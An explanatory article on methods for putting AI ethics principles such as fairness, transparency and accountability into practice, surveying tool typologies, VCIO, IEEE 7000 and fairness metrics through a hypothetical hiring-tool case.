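# Putting AI ethics principles into practice: the methods, and who is responsible for what

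## What are AI ethics principles, and why is agreeing on them not enough?

An AI ethics principle is a general value that an artificial intelligence (AI) system, or the people who make it, should respect. Common examples are fairness, transparency, privacy and accountability. A principle is typically a short statement, such as "AI should be fair", without instructions for carrying it out. Governments, companies, professional associations and international bodies have published at least two hundred documents containing such principles, and the lists are much alike. There is far less agreement on how to put the principles into practice: which tests to run, what counts as passing, who is responsible for the result and who checks it. Researchers use the words "methods" and "tools" for anything concrete that helps to carry out a principle, from a questionnaire to an audit to a technical standard.

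### The wave of principles

Most of the documents appeared within about three years. *Worldwide AI ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, 2023) covers 200 of them from 37 countries; 129 date from 2017 to 2019, and 61 from 2018 alone. The issuers included Google, Microsoft, IBM and SAP, a committee of the UK House of Lords, the engineers' association IEEE and a global federation of trade unions. Many wanted guidance on a technology that was spreading quickly into courts, banks and hospitals. Critics suspected some companies of hoping to prevent legislation, and "ethics washing" became the common name for ethical commitments that don't change how a company works.

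Several research teams then compared the documents. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, read 84 and grouped their contents under eleven principles. Transparency appeared in 73 of the 84, justice and fairness in 68, non-maleficence (the duty to avoid harm) and responsibility in 60 each, and privacy in 47. The other six, including dignity and solidarity, each appeared in fewer than half, and no principle appeared in all. The documents come mostly from rich countries. Even in Corrêa and colleagues' larger collection, South America, Africa and Oceania together account for less than 4.5% of the documents, perhaps partly because the team could read only five languages. Still, Morley, Floridi and colleagues (2019), in *From What to How*, found that the fifteen principles the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence released in May 2019 were remarkably similar to the European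 and American ones.

Documents that name the same principles can mean different things by them. Jobin and colleagues found that some documents treat fairness as the absence of bias, some as respect for diversity, and others as a right to appeal against a decision. Calls for transparency covered disclosing a system's source code, its limitations, and even the money invested in it. Privacy is a sharper example, which Corrêa and colleagues take from an earlier review by Fjeld and colleagues. A Chinese white paper of 2018 mentions that AI can gather information beyond what people have consented to give, while an Indian discussion paper calls for a public informed enough to give real consent.

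Morley and colleagues call the consensus "fragile" because of such differences and because the principles have no legal force, so a company or a country can switch to a more convenient set at any time. They say the debate had concentrated on the "what" of AI ethics and neglected the "how", and they went on to sort the available methods into a typology.

### Two sets that still matter

Two of the 2019 lists have lasted longer than most because lawmakers drew on them. One comes from the High-Level Expert Group on AI, which the European Commission appointed. The group published a draft in December 2018, received more than 500 comments and presented the final text on 8 April 2019. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) defines trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust, and sets seven requirements for it.

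| Requirement | What it involves |
|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | People can make informed decisions, and humans keep oversight of the system |
| Technical robustness and safety | The system is secure, accurate and reproducible, with a fallback plan in case something goes wrong |
| Privacy and data governance | Respect for data protection, and control over the quality of data and access to it |
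| Transparency | People know that they are dealing with AI and what it can and cannot do; decisions are traceable and come with an explanation suited to the listener |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | No unfair bias, access for everyone regardless of disability, and a part for stakeholders throughout the system's life |
| Societal and environmental well-being | Benefit to all human beings, future generations included, and care for the environment |
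| Accountability | Someone answers for the system and its outcomes, auditors can assess it, and people have accessible redress |

The group followed up in July 2020 with a self-assessment checklist for developers and deployers. The Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Appendix* on international principles notes that the EU AI Act refers to the guidelines.

The other list is the work of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of 38 mostly wealthy countries. Ministers adopted the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) on 22 May 2019, and revisions followed in 2023 and 2024, in large part to take account of generative AI. It contains five principles:

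- inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being
- respect for the law, for human rights and for democratic values, among them fairness and privacy
- transparency and explainability
- robustness, security and safety
- accountability

The Recommendation is a political commitment with no legal force. It now has 47 adherents, by the OECD's count. The EU, the Council of Europe, the United States and the United Nations use its definitions of "AI system" and of the stages of a system's life in their laws, frameworks or guidance.

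### What "be fair" leaves open

In a hypothetical case, a software vendor sells a tool that reads job applications and ranks them. An employer with 2,000 applicants for 40 customer-service jobs buys the tool, and its recruiters read only the top 200 applications. The vendor trained the tool on past applications and recruiters' decisions about them. Both companies have published AI principles that include fairness.

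A hiring tool ranks one applicant, who spent five years caring for a parent, in 900th place. It ranks a man with matching qualifications and no career gap in 50th. Aristotle's rule of treating like cases alike cannot show whether this is unfair, because people can disagree about which likenesses matter. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says the rule "commands assent and settles nothing". The vendor can argue that recent experience counts in this job and that the tool treats every five-year gap the same way. The applicant can answer that caring falls mostly on women, so penalizing gaps in effect penalizes women. Both are defending fairness, but they understand it differently. *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (Mittelstadt, 2019) uses a philosophers' term for such ideas, "essentially contested concepts", meaning that people can rationally and sincerely hold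 different readings of them, which lead to different requirements.

Suppose the vendor agrees to remove career gaps from the calculation, and the tool then matches past recruiters' decisions 80 times in 100 instead of 84. By the vendor's measure, making the tool fairer has made it less accurate. But if past recruiters were wrong to turn carers away, part of the earlier accuracy came from copying their mistake, so the drop may not be a real loss.

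Privacy can conflict with checking for bias. To find out whether the tool ranks disabled applicants lower, somebody has to know who is disabled, and many applicants would rather not tell a prospective employer. Jobin and colleagues found much the same conflict in the guidelines, between calls for ever larger and more diverse datasets to remove bias and calls to give individuals more control over their data. The principles come with no order of precedence. *(No) Separation of Concerns* (2026), a paper on ethics for software engineers, treats this as a familiar problem in applied ethics, where two principles conflict and the practitioner has no way to tell which comes first.

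Even if everyone agreed that the carer should be higher on the list, someone would still have to act. The vendor could retrain the tool. The employer could have its recruiters read all 500 applications, or could have asked the vendor before buying the tool how it had tested for this problem. A recruiter could have looked further down the list. Under the OECD principles, everyone who plays an active part is accountable "based on their roles". This is sensible, but it leaves others to work out what those roles are. The wider collection of guidelines is no clearer. Jobin and colleagues found that few guidelines define responsibility or accountability, and that they name different responsible parties, including developers, designers, institutions and the industry as a whole.

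### The AI lifecycle and the people in it

To work out the roles, one needs to know the stages a system goes through, which people in the field call the AI lifecycle. In the OECD's version, it runs from planning and design, through collecting data, building or adapting a model and testing it, to making the system available, operating and monitoring it, and retiring it. Teams often return to earlier stages. In the hiring case, the vendor sees a market for a ranking tool, gathers old applications, trains a model and tests it. The employer then sets the cut-off at 200 and, ideally, monitors who gets through. Early choices limit later ones, so by the time the employer installs the tool, its staff can no longer change the decision to have it learn from past recruiters. The vendor cannot tell from its own test results how a cut-off at 200 will affect this employer's applicants.

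The vendor is the *developer*, whoever builds a model or system. The EU AI Act uses a slightly different legal term, "provider", for whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under their own name. If the vendor built its tool on another company's large language model, that company is involved too. The employer is the *deployer*, an organisation that uses a system under its own authority. The applicants are *affected people*, whether or not they use the software themselves. Regulators write and enforce rules, auditors examine systems against stated criteria, standards bodies draft technical norms, and campaign groups and unions put pressure on all of them. The OECD distinguishes "AI actors", who play an active role in the lifecycle, from the broader group of "stakeholders", which also includes everyone a system affects. The rejected applicant is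 a stakeholder but not an actor, so she has few duties under the principles and little power, but the actors owe her information that would let her challenge the output.

### Mittelstadt's comparison with medicine

Mittelstadt argues that we should expect little from AI ethics principles on their own. These principles closely resemble the four classic principles of medical ethics (respect for autonomy, beneficence, non-maleficence and justice). The resemblance gave them credibility because "principlism", the practice of reasoning from a few shared principles, has had real influence in medicine. But Mittelstadt argues that medicine met four conditions that AI development does not.

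The first is a common aim. Doctors pursue the patient's health and have a fiduciary duty, a formal obligation to put the patient's interests first. AI developers have no equivalent of the patient, and in private companies their main duty is to shareholders. Ethical decisions become a competition when the vendor wants sales, the employer wants a shortlist quickly and cheaply, and the applicant wants someone to read her application.

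People who share an aim may still disagree about what it requires. *Beyond the principle-practice gap* (Do-Ngoc and Carmel, 2026) draws on interviews with fourteen people involved in building or governing AI systems against human trafficking, from law enforcement, companies, research and survivor support. People in this field broadly share a commitment to ending exploitation, but the interviewees had different views of what responsible action required, in part because investigators' work depends on evidence and support workers' on safety. Do-Ngoc and Carmel therefore doubt the usual view that the principle is finished and only the practice falls short. They argue that people work out what a principle means as they deal with particular data and users. Fourteen interviews cannot show how common this is, but they are evidence against the hope that good will and a common cause would be enough.

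Medicine also has a long history of defining what makes a good doctor, which goes back to the Hippocratic Oath. The profession has revised its definitions after its worst failures. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 followed the Nazi experiments on prisoners, and the Belmont Report of 1978 followed the Tuskegee syphilis study in the United States. AI developers come from many disciplines and share no such history. The codes of ethics of their two largest associations, the IEEE and the ACM, are short and theoretical by comparison. A doctor also usually sees what a treatment does, but the vendor's engineers will never meet the woman in 900th place, and so many people worked on the tool that nobody can easily trace her ranking to one of them.

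Hospitals have ethics committees, licensing boards and precedents to help put principles into practice, so a doctor seldom reasons directly from a principle and instead follows a policy that already takes it into account. Mittelstadt found no equivalent with a proven record in AI development. Methods for bringing values into engineering design existed, but researchers had tried them mostly in universities, where delays didn't lose anyone money.

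This premise contains what is probably his strongest point, because the point would hold even if AI development became a profession. Agreement on a principle does not extend to the rules that people derive from it. The vendor and the employer both believe in fairness, but their agreement supports neither the rule "ignore career gaps" nor its opposite. Someone has to justify each step from the principle to a rule separately, using the facts of the case.

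The last condition is accountability. A negligent doctor can be sued for malpractice and lose their licence. The IEEE and the ACM can expel a member, but that person can still write software. Mittelstadt cites a meta-analysis which found that having a code of conduct had no discernible effect on unethical behaviour unless the organisation built the code into its culture and enforced it.

This part of the argument is the most out of date. In 2019 there was no general law on AI, but the EU now has one, with separate duties for the vendor and the employer. Those duties are still much weaker than a doctor's duty of loyalty to a patient. Principles that nothing enforces also still draw the same complaint. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026), a case study of OpenAI, reports that scholars increasingly warn of principles remaining abstract or symbolic.

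Mittelstadt would keep principles, but he also calls for binding accountability structures, case studies of systems in actual use, licences for developers of high-risk systems, and scrutiny of business models as well as individual engineers. He expects disagreement to persist and thinks it is a mistake to try to engineer it away.

### What can be said for principles

Morley, Elhalal and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics as a service*, draw the opposite conclusion from the medical precedent. They argue that medical ethics and research ethics show that people can turn abstract principles into working protection, so the effort is not futile. They compare principles to a constitution, which nobody criticises for failing to regulate medical appliances, because specific legislation does that. The comparison is fair, but it concedes that principles are not enough on their own. Constitutions work because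 parliaments legislate under them and courts enforce them, and the principles of 2019 came with neither. Mittelstadt doubted that AI development could repeat medicine's success without medicine's institutions, so the reply holds only if AI development can acquire some of its own. The history of medicine is mildly encouraging here, because several of its present safeguards for research subjects date only from the decades after 1945, when scandal had made the need plain.

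Principles may also be useful before anyone has specified what they require. A value that a profession keeps repeating to newcomers affects what they notice and what they would be ashamed to do. Doctors once assumed that they knew best, and the broad principle of respect for patient autonomy changed how they understood their job as well as the forms they filled in. Rules work better when people already hold the value behind them. A doctor who believes in autonomy makes sure the patient has understood the operation rather than settling for a signature. Similarly, an engineer at the vendor who already has fairness in mind might ask about career gaps before any customer or regulator does.

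The strength of this defence depends on whether such a norm can take hold in AI companies. The research on codes suggests that publishing a list of principles will not make that possible. If the engineer's manager dismisses the question because the release is due on Friday, the principle has influenced the engineer without changing the tool.

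## How are the practical methods categorised?

If the engineer's manager takes the question about career gaps seriously, somebody at the vendor has to decide how to respond. They could run a statistical test for bias, fill in a questionnaire, record where the training data came from or hire an auditor. Researchers have collected hundreds of such methods, and several teams have sorted them so that people can find one that suits their job and their project's stage. The sorting has also revealed gaps, which depended a good deal on whether a team sorted the methods by the principle each one serves, its type, or the people involved.

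### Principles and stages

The typology by Morley and colleagues is a grid. Its five rows are principles: beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence, autonomy, justice, and explicability, which covers whether people can understand a system and whether someone is accountable for it. Its seven columns are lifecycle stages, from the business case to monitoring. To fill the grid, the team checked more than a thousand search results, reviewed 425 sources and broke each principle down into more concrete requirements. Justice, for example, became requirements such as accessibility, auditability, redress and avoiding unfair bias. *The Third Moment of AI Ethics* (Hladikova, Wang and Martinho, 2025) counts 106 tools and methods in the grid.

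A developer reading along the non-maleficence row first finds a set of privacy principles for the planning stage. Later entries include a program that removes unneeded data, a tutorial on training models to resist deliberately misleading inputs, and a procedure for auditing privacy once the system is in use.

Other rows are less evenly filled, and nearly all the methods for beneficence belong to the planning stages. The biggest cluster in the grid is for explicability at the testing stage, mostly statistical techniques for working out which inputs influenced a model's output. Morley and colleagues suspect that there are so many of these because mathematics can handle this part of the problem, and they doubt that the results give people meaningful explanations. The deployment column contains very few methods. In the hiring case, the vendor would find many methods for working out why the carer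 came 900th, but few for judging what recruiters do with the ranking.

Most of the entries were also hard to use, because they came with sparse instructions or required a lot of skill. Hladikova and colleagues later checked which of the tools still existed and built an open-source website based on the typology. They sent a survey about it to 40 self-driving car companies and received nine responses. That is too few to generalise from, but the practitioners who commented still wanted more detail, precise instructions and examples.

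Morley and colleagues acknowledge that sorting by stage has a drawback. A team already building its system might look at the planning columns and conclude that it is too late to consult the people affected, although it is never too late to do so.

### Kinds of method

A 2023 scheme sorts the same 106 references by what each one offers. The categories include algorithms, software libraries, metrics, checklists, standards, training courses, audits and licences. Some references propose more than one approach, so there are 137 in total. Algorithms make up 26% of them, conceptual frameworks 18% and software 12%. In a separate count of the ethical issues that the approaches address, privacy, fairness and explainability together make up over half and accountability makes up 10%.

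Algorithms and software mostly address those three issues, while broader concerns tend to get frameworks and process models. This is because an engineer can adjust a vendor's model until some fairness score improves, if fairness is treated as a property of the model, but no adjustment will answer whether employers should hold years spent caring for others against people. The percentages are therefore a fair guide to where technical work is feasible, but a poor guide to which issues matter most. They also reflect what each method's inventors say it addresses, whether or not it succeeds.

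The OECD uses a simpler division into three types. Technical tools deal with matters such as bias detection and security, procedural tools guide people in running a project or managing its risks, and educational tools inform or train people, including those a system affects. The framework in the OECD's *Tools for trustworthy AI* (2021) also has fields for who made a tool, in which country, and what kind of organisation the maker is, such as a company, a university or a trade union. The framework helps people compare tools in different settings, but as the OECD's *From principles to practice* explains, it is not designed to assess their quality.

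Unlike the academic collections, the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* is still growing. Entries from June 2026 include a benchmark from Salesforce for AI agents that manage customer relations, and a project to give AI models energy ratings. The OECD neither vets nor endorses what it lists. A program automatically collects some of the entries from the code-sharing site GitHub, choosing AI projects in the top tenth for popularity under a given principle, and ChatGPT labels them by principle, purpose, stage and intended user. The OECD files all of these as technical tools. The catalogue is therefore a good place to look for recent software, but its mix of entries is not reliable evidence of what the field as a whole is working on.

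### Who applies a method and who reads the result

Ayling and Chapman (2021), in *Putting AI ethics to work*, compared AI ethics tools with older practices such as environmental impact assessment and financial audit. They gathered 169 documents between May 2019 and December 2020 and kept the 39 that contained a practical tool. Of these, 16 were impact assessments, 16 were audits and seven were technical or design tools. The documents use "impact assessment" and "audit" loosely, so sorting them took some judgement. Ayling and Chapman used "impact assessment" for forecasts of possible effects and "audit" for examinations of something already under way.

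They add to the earlier work a distinction between the people who apply a tool and the people who use its output. Developers, delivery managers and quality-assurance staff mostly apply the tools, and senior managers mostly read the results. Some tools also produce material that shareholders, citizens or oversight bodies could use, but only two of the 39 involve a system's users in applying them. Nearly all are for self-assessment, generally with no requirement to publish anything. The vendor could follow one of these tools conscientiously and pass the findings from its engineers to its directors without the employer or any applicant learning that an assessment had happened.

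Ayling and Chapman also treat purchasing as a separate stage. A third of the impact assessments concerned buying AI systems from outside vendors. The employer has most influence at this stage, since it cannot retrain the tool but can refuse to sign until the vendor answers its questions. Morley and colleagues' columns follow a developer's project and don't include a customer's decision to buy.

### Actors and stages

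Kuehnert, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance*, examined which tools are available to whom, and for which stages of the work. They found 1,313 papers through searches and added the contents of five earlier reviews, including those of Morley and colleagues and of Ayling and Chapman. They kept 226 tools that gave concrete guidance and were reasonably clear about the people or stages they addressed. They then placed each tool in a matrix of six groups of people and nine stages, often in several cells. Two of the researchers labelled a sample separately and largely agreed. Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance, was 0.88 for stages and 0.82 for groups.

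The percentages they report are for the 82 tools whose own documentation mentioned some check of usability or effectiveness, which they call "validated".

| Group | Whom it covers | In the hiring case | Share of validated tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders | Executives and senior managers | Directors of the vendor and of the employer | 18.3% |
| Designers | Product managers, domain and compliance experts | The vendor's product manager | 53.7% |
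| Developers | Data scientists and engineers | The vendor's engineers | 78.0% |
| "Deployers" | Testers, auditors, impact assessors, system integrators | The vendor's testers, and whoever connects the tool to the employer's software | Roughly a third |
| End users | People who use the output in their work | The recruiters | 11.0% |
| Affected communities | People the system affects, and their advocates | The applicants | 9.8% |

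The shares add up to more than 100% because a tool can address several groups. Kuehnert and colleagues give no overall figure for deployers, so "roughly a third" comes from counting the tools listed in their appendix.

The tools are spread just as unevenly across the stages. Of the validated tools, 59.8% cover statistical modelling (choosing and fitting the model), 26.8% cover monitoring, 23.2% cover deployment and 17.1% cover "value proposition", the decision whether to use AI at all. Only two cover every stage: an accountability framework from the US Government Accountability Office and a fairness checklist from Microsoft.

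These gaps matter because work done at one stage may not carry over to the next. Kuehnert and colleagues cite research on a child abuse hotline, where staff who saw the same algorithmic output made different decisions, and senior call workers were more likely to refer a case for investigation. Similarly, the vendor's engineers could remove every measurable bias from the ranking and still not know whether one recruiter skips applicants with career gaps while another reads their applications carefully.

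For the stage of deciding whether to build a system, the matrix lists no validated tool for end users and only one for affected communities, Microsoft's "community jury", which brings members of the public into the discussion. Kuehnert and colleagues conclude that existing tools help these groups to act only after deployment, when harm may already have happened. Their examples of such tools are a browser extension that helps people see who may be targeting them with political advertisements, and a technique for checking whether a company trained a model on someone's writing.

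The paper's appendix gives a less bleak picture. For affected communities, it lists five tools at the problem formulation stage, when a team turns a business need into a technical task, and two at the monitoring stage. But one of the five is a method for assessing effects on fundamental rights, which an organisation carries out on other people's behalf, so a tool listed for a group is not always one its members can use. If we count only the tools the rejected applicant could use herself, the bleak conclusion is probably about right.

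A count of tools is a weak measure of need. Ten similar software kits for measuring bias count ten times as much as one good guide for directors. Directors may also rely on internal guidance that never appears in an academic database. These limitations alone are unlikely to explain the large differences, such as 78.0% against 9.8%, and an empty cell is informative however one counts. Every review finds the same concentration on developers, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the later reviews included the earlier collections and so partly count the same tools again. The absence of regulators is not a finding, because Kuehnert and colleagues left out tools for governments by design.

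The row for deployers is the easiest to misread because the word has two meanings. Under the EU AI Act, the deployer in the hiring case is the employer. Kuehnert and colleagues use the word for whoever tests a model beyond its training data, pilots it and fits it into existing systems. Many of the tools in this row are software for testers, such as FairTest, which searches a model's behaviour for unwarranted associations. An employer that bought a finished product may have neither the staff nor the access to run these tools.

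The employer's people appear in several rows of the matrix. Its directors are leaders, its recruiters are end users, and the technician who installs the tool is a deployer. The vendor's testers are deployers too. The matrix doesn't separate one company from another, because its purpose is to work out who within an organisation should do what. The law separates the companies first and then assigns duties to each.

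In the paper, "deployers" has a different meaning from the legal one, which covers organisations like the employer. Neither the finding that a third of the validated tools address deployers nor the summary's mention of deployers among the neglected groups therefore shows how well employers are supplied. The better evidence is the 11.0% for end users, together with some unknown part of the 18.3% for leaders. It suggests, though only indirectly, that employers have few tools to work with.

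### One method in every scheme

Suppose the vendor publishes a model card, a short document that describes a model's intended use, performance and limits. In Morley and colleagues' grid, it fits best under explicability, somewhere around building and testing. Anyone looking for ways to be more transparent would find it there, but would not learn who is supposed to read it.

In a classification by kind of method, the card is a declaration, like a datasheet for a dataset. As a declaration, it describes the model without changing it, so an engineer who wants to reduce the penalty for career gaps has to look under algorithms or software instead. In the OECD's division, the card could count as technical, because that category includes technical documentation. It could equally be part of a procedure if the vendor requires a completed card before every release.

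Ayling and Chapman cite model cards as a form of documentation, which they place among technical and design tools. They note that such documents can later serve as evidence in an audit, which gives the card a use outside the company. But grouping the card with engineers' tools makes it easy to forget that the employer might want to see it before buying.

In the matrix by Kuehnert and colleagues, the model card appears in 24 of the 54 cells, covering leaders, developers, end users and affected communities at six of the nine stages. It is missing from the deployment and monitoring stages. It is also missing from the deployers' row, which is odd because testers and integrators seem obvious readers.

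The matrix contains only two validated tools for affected communities at the data collection stage, one of which is the model card. But Kuehnert and colleagues cite research which found that the cards' emphasis on accuracy leads people to overlook other harms. The carer in 900th place may never see the vendor's card, and if she did, she would learn about the model in general but not about the employer's decision to stop at the top 200.

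### A plainer grouping

Grouping the methods by purpose is simpler for someone who has to put the principles into practice. The groups overlap. For example, an auditor may rely on a test that an engineer ran, and a standard may require an impact assessment.

- Requirements, tests and documentation turn a principle into something people can check. The vendor might measure how often applicants with career gaps reach the top 200, and write down the result.
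- Impact assessments look ahead. Before buying the tool, the employer might ask which applicants it could harm and what to do about it.
- Audits compare a system or an organisation with stated criteria, using evidence. An outside firm might examine a year of the tool's rankings.
- Internal governance settles who decides and who answers for the decision, for instance whether an engineer with doubts can delay Friday's release.
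- Standards and codes set common expectations, so that the vendor does not have to invent its own tests and the employer can compare one vendor with another.

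## How is a principle turned into something that can be tested?

To test whether a hiring tool is "fair", an engineer needs a criterion that specifies what to count and what result is good enough, such as women reaching the shortlist at no less than 80% of the rate for men. Many teams never get this specific. Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Software Engineering for Responsible AI*, interviewed 21 scientists and engineers at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, and found that projects mostly left ethical requirements out or stated them as broad objectives. One interviewee described a project to forecast grass yields and said that people felt good about its environmental benefit. The benefit motivated the work, but nobody had to verify it. Commercial vendors may do better or worse.

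Two methods are meant to make principles testable. The VCIO model starts with a list of values and breaks each one down until it reaches something observable. A team following the IEEE 7000 standard instead starts by identifying the people a system will affect and finding out what they value.

### VCIO: from a value to an observation

VCIO stands for values, criteria, indicators and observables. The AI Ethics Impact Group, a team from computer science, philosophy, engineering and the social sciences, presented it in a report from Bertelsmann Stiftung (2020) and the German engineering association VDE. A *value* is a general concern, such as justice. A *criterion* defines when a system fulfils or violates the value. People usually cannot see directly whether a system meets a criterion, so they need *indicators*, which take the form of questions. The *observables* are the possible answers, ranked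 from best to worst.

Nobody can deduce one level from the level above. In the report's example, everyone wants a lake's water to be good, but people who drink from it and people who fish in it need different criteria. They will disagree about phosphate, because a low concentration suits drinking water better than it suits the fish. Measuring the phosphate precisely doesn't settle how much there should be.

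Hauschke and Hildebrandt (2022), in *VCIO based description of systems for AI trustworthiness characterisation*, turned the model into a VDE specification with answers on a scale from A to G. One of its criteria for fairness concerns the development of the system. Suppose the vendor in the hiring case has written down a definition of fairness but never used it, and calculates a single fairness measure. Four of the indicators would then look like this:

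| Indicator | The vendor's answer | What an A requires |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a commitment to a definition of fairness? | A definition exists | Applicants and marginalised groups help to write it; the vendor applies it throughout the lifecycle and publishes it with reasons |
| Are there metrics to track fairness? | One metric | Several metrics that fit the definition, developed with the same groups and open to the public |
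| Has anyone analysed the data for harmful bias? | Only for common, easily spotted biases | A public datasheet that covers the sources, the methods and the reasons for each countermeasure |
| Has anyone identified and justified trade-offs? | No | The same groups help to find and balance them, and can read the record |

The definition and the single metric each get an E, and the missing work on trade-offs gets a G. The specification sets no minimum grade, but a regulator or a buyer can. The employer could also use the grades to compare two vendors.

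However, these indicators grade the vendor's diligence rather than the tool's results. Using a single metric earns an E whatever the result, so a tool that shortlists women half as often as men could get the same grades as a tool with no gap. The grades also depend on questions that may not suit every product. In *Implementing AI ethics*, Martin, Schmidt and Hillerbrand (2025) tried an extended version of the model on a robot that investigates radiological hazards and on a face-swapping system, and they argue that developers have to adapt the indicators to each use. They also add principles between values and criteria, because they hold that a value describes something good while a principle tells people how to act.

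### IEEE 7000: from stakeholders to requirements

IEEE approved its standard 7000 in June 2021, and the international standards bodies ISO and IEC adopted it the following year. Spiekermann and Winkler, who helped write the procedure, explain it in *Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000* (2022). In the hiring case, it would go roughly as follows.

1. The vendor describes how employers will use the tool and brings together people with a stake in it, such as recruiters, applicants and a carers' charity.
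2. They answer three questions, each from a moral theory. Which values would the tool help or harm if many employers used it (utilitarianism)? What would it do to people's character in the long run (virtue ethics)? Which values at stake do the team members consider so important that society should keep them (duty ethics)? The standard encourages a fourth question where the local culture has an ethical tradition of its own.
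3. The team groups the answers into "core values", such as fairness, and "value qualities", the particular ways in which a core value shows itself or suffers. Not holding years of caring against an applicant would be one. The team then fills gaps from the law and the philosophical literature.
4. Executives and stakeholders' representatives rank the core values. Among other things, they consider whether the company is using people merely as a means, and whether its leaders can personally accept responsibility for the order.
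5. Each value quality leads to an "ethical value requirement", ideally with a threshold. The vendor might require that applicants with a career gap reach the shortlist at least 95% as often as equally qualified applicants without one.
6. The team asks what could defeat each requirement and designs a control against it. The model might work out the gap from employment dates even after the engineers delete the field for gaps, so one control would be to delete the dates too.

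A numbered chain in a "Value Register" links each control to the value behind it, so an engineer who wonders two years later why the tool ignores dates can look up the reason. Some requirements concern the organisation instead of the software. For example, the employer might need recruiters to read a random sample of applications from below the cut-off.

Spiekermann and Winkler warn against starting from a ready-made list of values, as VCIO does. Students in Vienna analysed a system that tracks older customers inside a fashion shop. A group that had read a list of values named privacy as the main ethical issue. Another group skipped the list, visited the shop and talked to customers, who cared most about getting help quickly. This suggests that the list influenced the first group, but only the second group visited the shop, and the visit may have mattered more than the list. IEEE 7000 brings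 lists and laws back in at the ranking stage, so the shop could not drop privacy.

Students who applied the procedure to a telemedicine start-up found 54 ways its platform could harm a value and 63 ways it could promote one. The procedure can also change a product considerably. The chief technology officer of Yoma, a UNICEF platform, estimated an "80–85% change" in how one designs a system, and said he would use the method again. At the telemedicine company, management had fixed the business purpose before the exercise and was reluctant to change it. These reports come from people who developed the standard, so they show that the procedure can work with willing partners, but not how an ordinary vendor would fare.

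IEEE 7000 also gives no specific guidance on designing algorithms to apply values such as fairness, according to its international edition, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2022). After applying the standard, the vendor would have a threshold of 95% but would have to look elsewhere for ways to reach it.

### Design patterns

Software engineers have long collected "patterns", reusable solutions to recurring problems. Lu and colleagues propose a set for responsible AI, based on their interviews, the literature and existing practice. For each pattern, they list who would use it, the lifecycle stage it applies to, the principles it serves, its benefits and drawbacks, and existing examples.

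One pattern lets people shut down an AI component, or override or reverse its decisions. Recruiters who distrusted the ranking could then switch it off and read applications in order of arrival. A "continuous validator" keeps testing the system after launch and raises an alert when results drift, which would help if the employer began to recruit for a different kind of job. An "audit black box" logs what the system did so that investigators can later reconstruct what happened.

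The entries on drawbacks are useful because other catalogues of methods often leave drawbacks out. For example, logging slows a system down, and continuous validation is hard to apply to risks that nobody can quantify. But a pattern only helps a team that knows what it wants to achieve. A team that wants a validator for fairness first has to choose one of several measures of fairness.

### One shortlist, two results

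Suppose the employer uses the tool for another vacancy and 1,000 people apply. The tool shortlists everyone above a fixed score. The employer has a record of which applicants are qualified.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 600 | 400 |
| Shortlisted | 120 | 56 |
| **Selection rate** | **20%** | **14%** |
| Qualified | 240 | 110 |
| Qualified and shortlisted | 96 | 44 |
| **True-positive rate** | **40%** | **40%** |

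The selection rate is the share of a group's applicants who reach the shortlist. Under the *four-fifths rule*, each group's rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. Here the ratio is 14 to 20, or 70%, so the tool fails the test.

*Equal opportunity* requires the true-positive rate, the share of qualified applicants who reach the shortlist, to be the same for each group. The tool shortlists 96 of 240 qualified men and 44 of 110 qualified women. Both rates are 40%, so it passes this test.

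The results differ because 40% of the men are qualified but only 27.5% of the women. If the same share of qualified people is shortlisted from each group, the group with a larger share of qualified people will have a higher selection rate. The shortlisted qualified men are 16% of all male applicants, and the shortlisted qualified women are 11% of all female applicants. This accounts for five of the six percentage points between the selection rates of 20% and 14%. The other point comes from the unqualified people shortlisted, 24 men and 12 women. Even a tool that shortlisted every qualified applicant and nobody else would not help, because the selection rates would be 40% and 27.5%, a ratio of 0.69.

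Asking for every kind of fairness at once makes things worse. The 2020 VCIO report gives its best answer on bias in training data to a system that ensures demographic parity, equalised odds and equal opportunity together. Demographic parity means equal selection rates. Equalised odds means that the groups have equal true-positive rates and also equal false-positive rates, the share of unqualified applicants who get through. Call the share of a group that is qualified *p*, the true-positive rate *t* and the false-positive rate *f*. The selection rate is then

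*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f* = *f* + *p*(*t* − *f*).

Suppose a tool shortlists the same share *t* of qualified men and women, and the same share *f* of unqualified men and women. If the share of applicants who are qualified, *p*, differs between men and women, the selection rates can be equal only when *t* = *f*. So unless *p* is the same for both groups, a tool can earn the top answer only if it shortlists qualified people no more often than unqualified people, which is no better than choosing at random.

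### Who chooses the measure

US employers once had a legal reason to prefer the four-fifths rule, which comes from federal guidelines of 1978. An employer that failed the test could still defend its selection procedure as job-related and necessary for the business, and the guidelines explained how to show this, according to the National Law Review. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the guidelines adopt an unconstitutional reading of the Civil Rights Act. In December the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission approved a final rule rescinding them, according to SHRM's *EEOC Rescinds Longstanding Employee Selection Guidelines* (2026). Employers can still be liable for neutral-looking practices that fall harder on one group, as Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) points out. The ratio remains a useful statistic, and New York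 City's bias audits of hiring tools rely on a similar one.

Choosing between the measures requires a judgment about what a fair employer owes its applicants, which arithmetic cannot provide. An employer may prefer equal opportunity because it wants people who can do the job. A women's group may object that fewer women count as qualified because earlier employers gave them fewer chances to gain experience, and that equal opportunity carries this disadvantage forward.

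In practice, whoever is writing the code often makes the choice. *Towards Implementing Responsible AI* (Sanderson, Lu and colleagues, 2022), which analyses the same CSIRO interviews, reports that when principles conflicted, projects often favoured one over the others without stakeholders weighing them together. Both methods for specifying values would take this decision away from the engineers. IEEE 7000 has executives and stakeholders' representatives rank the values. The VCIO report proposes that regulators set priorities for each kind of use, for instance by negotiating with everyone affected, and that users be allowed to go beyond the minimum.

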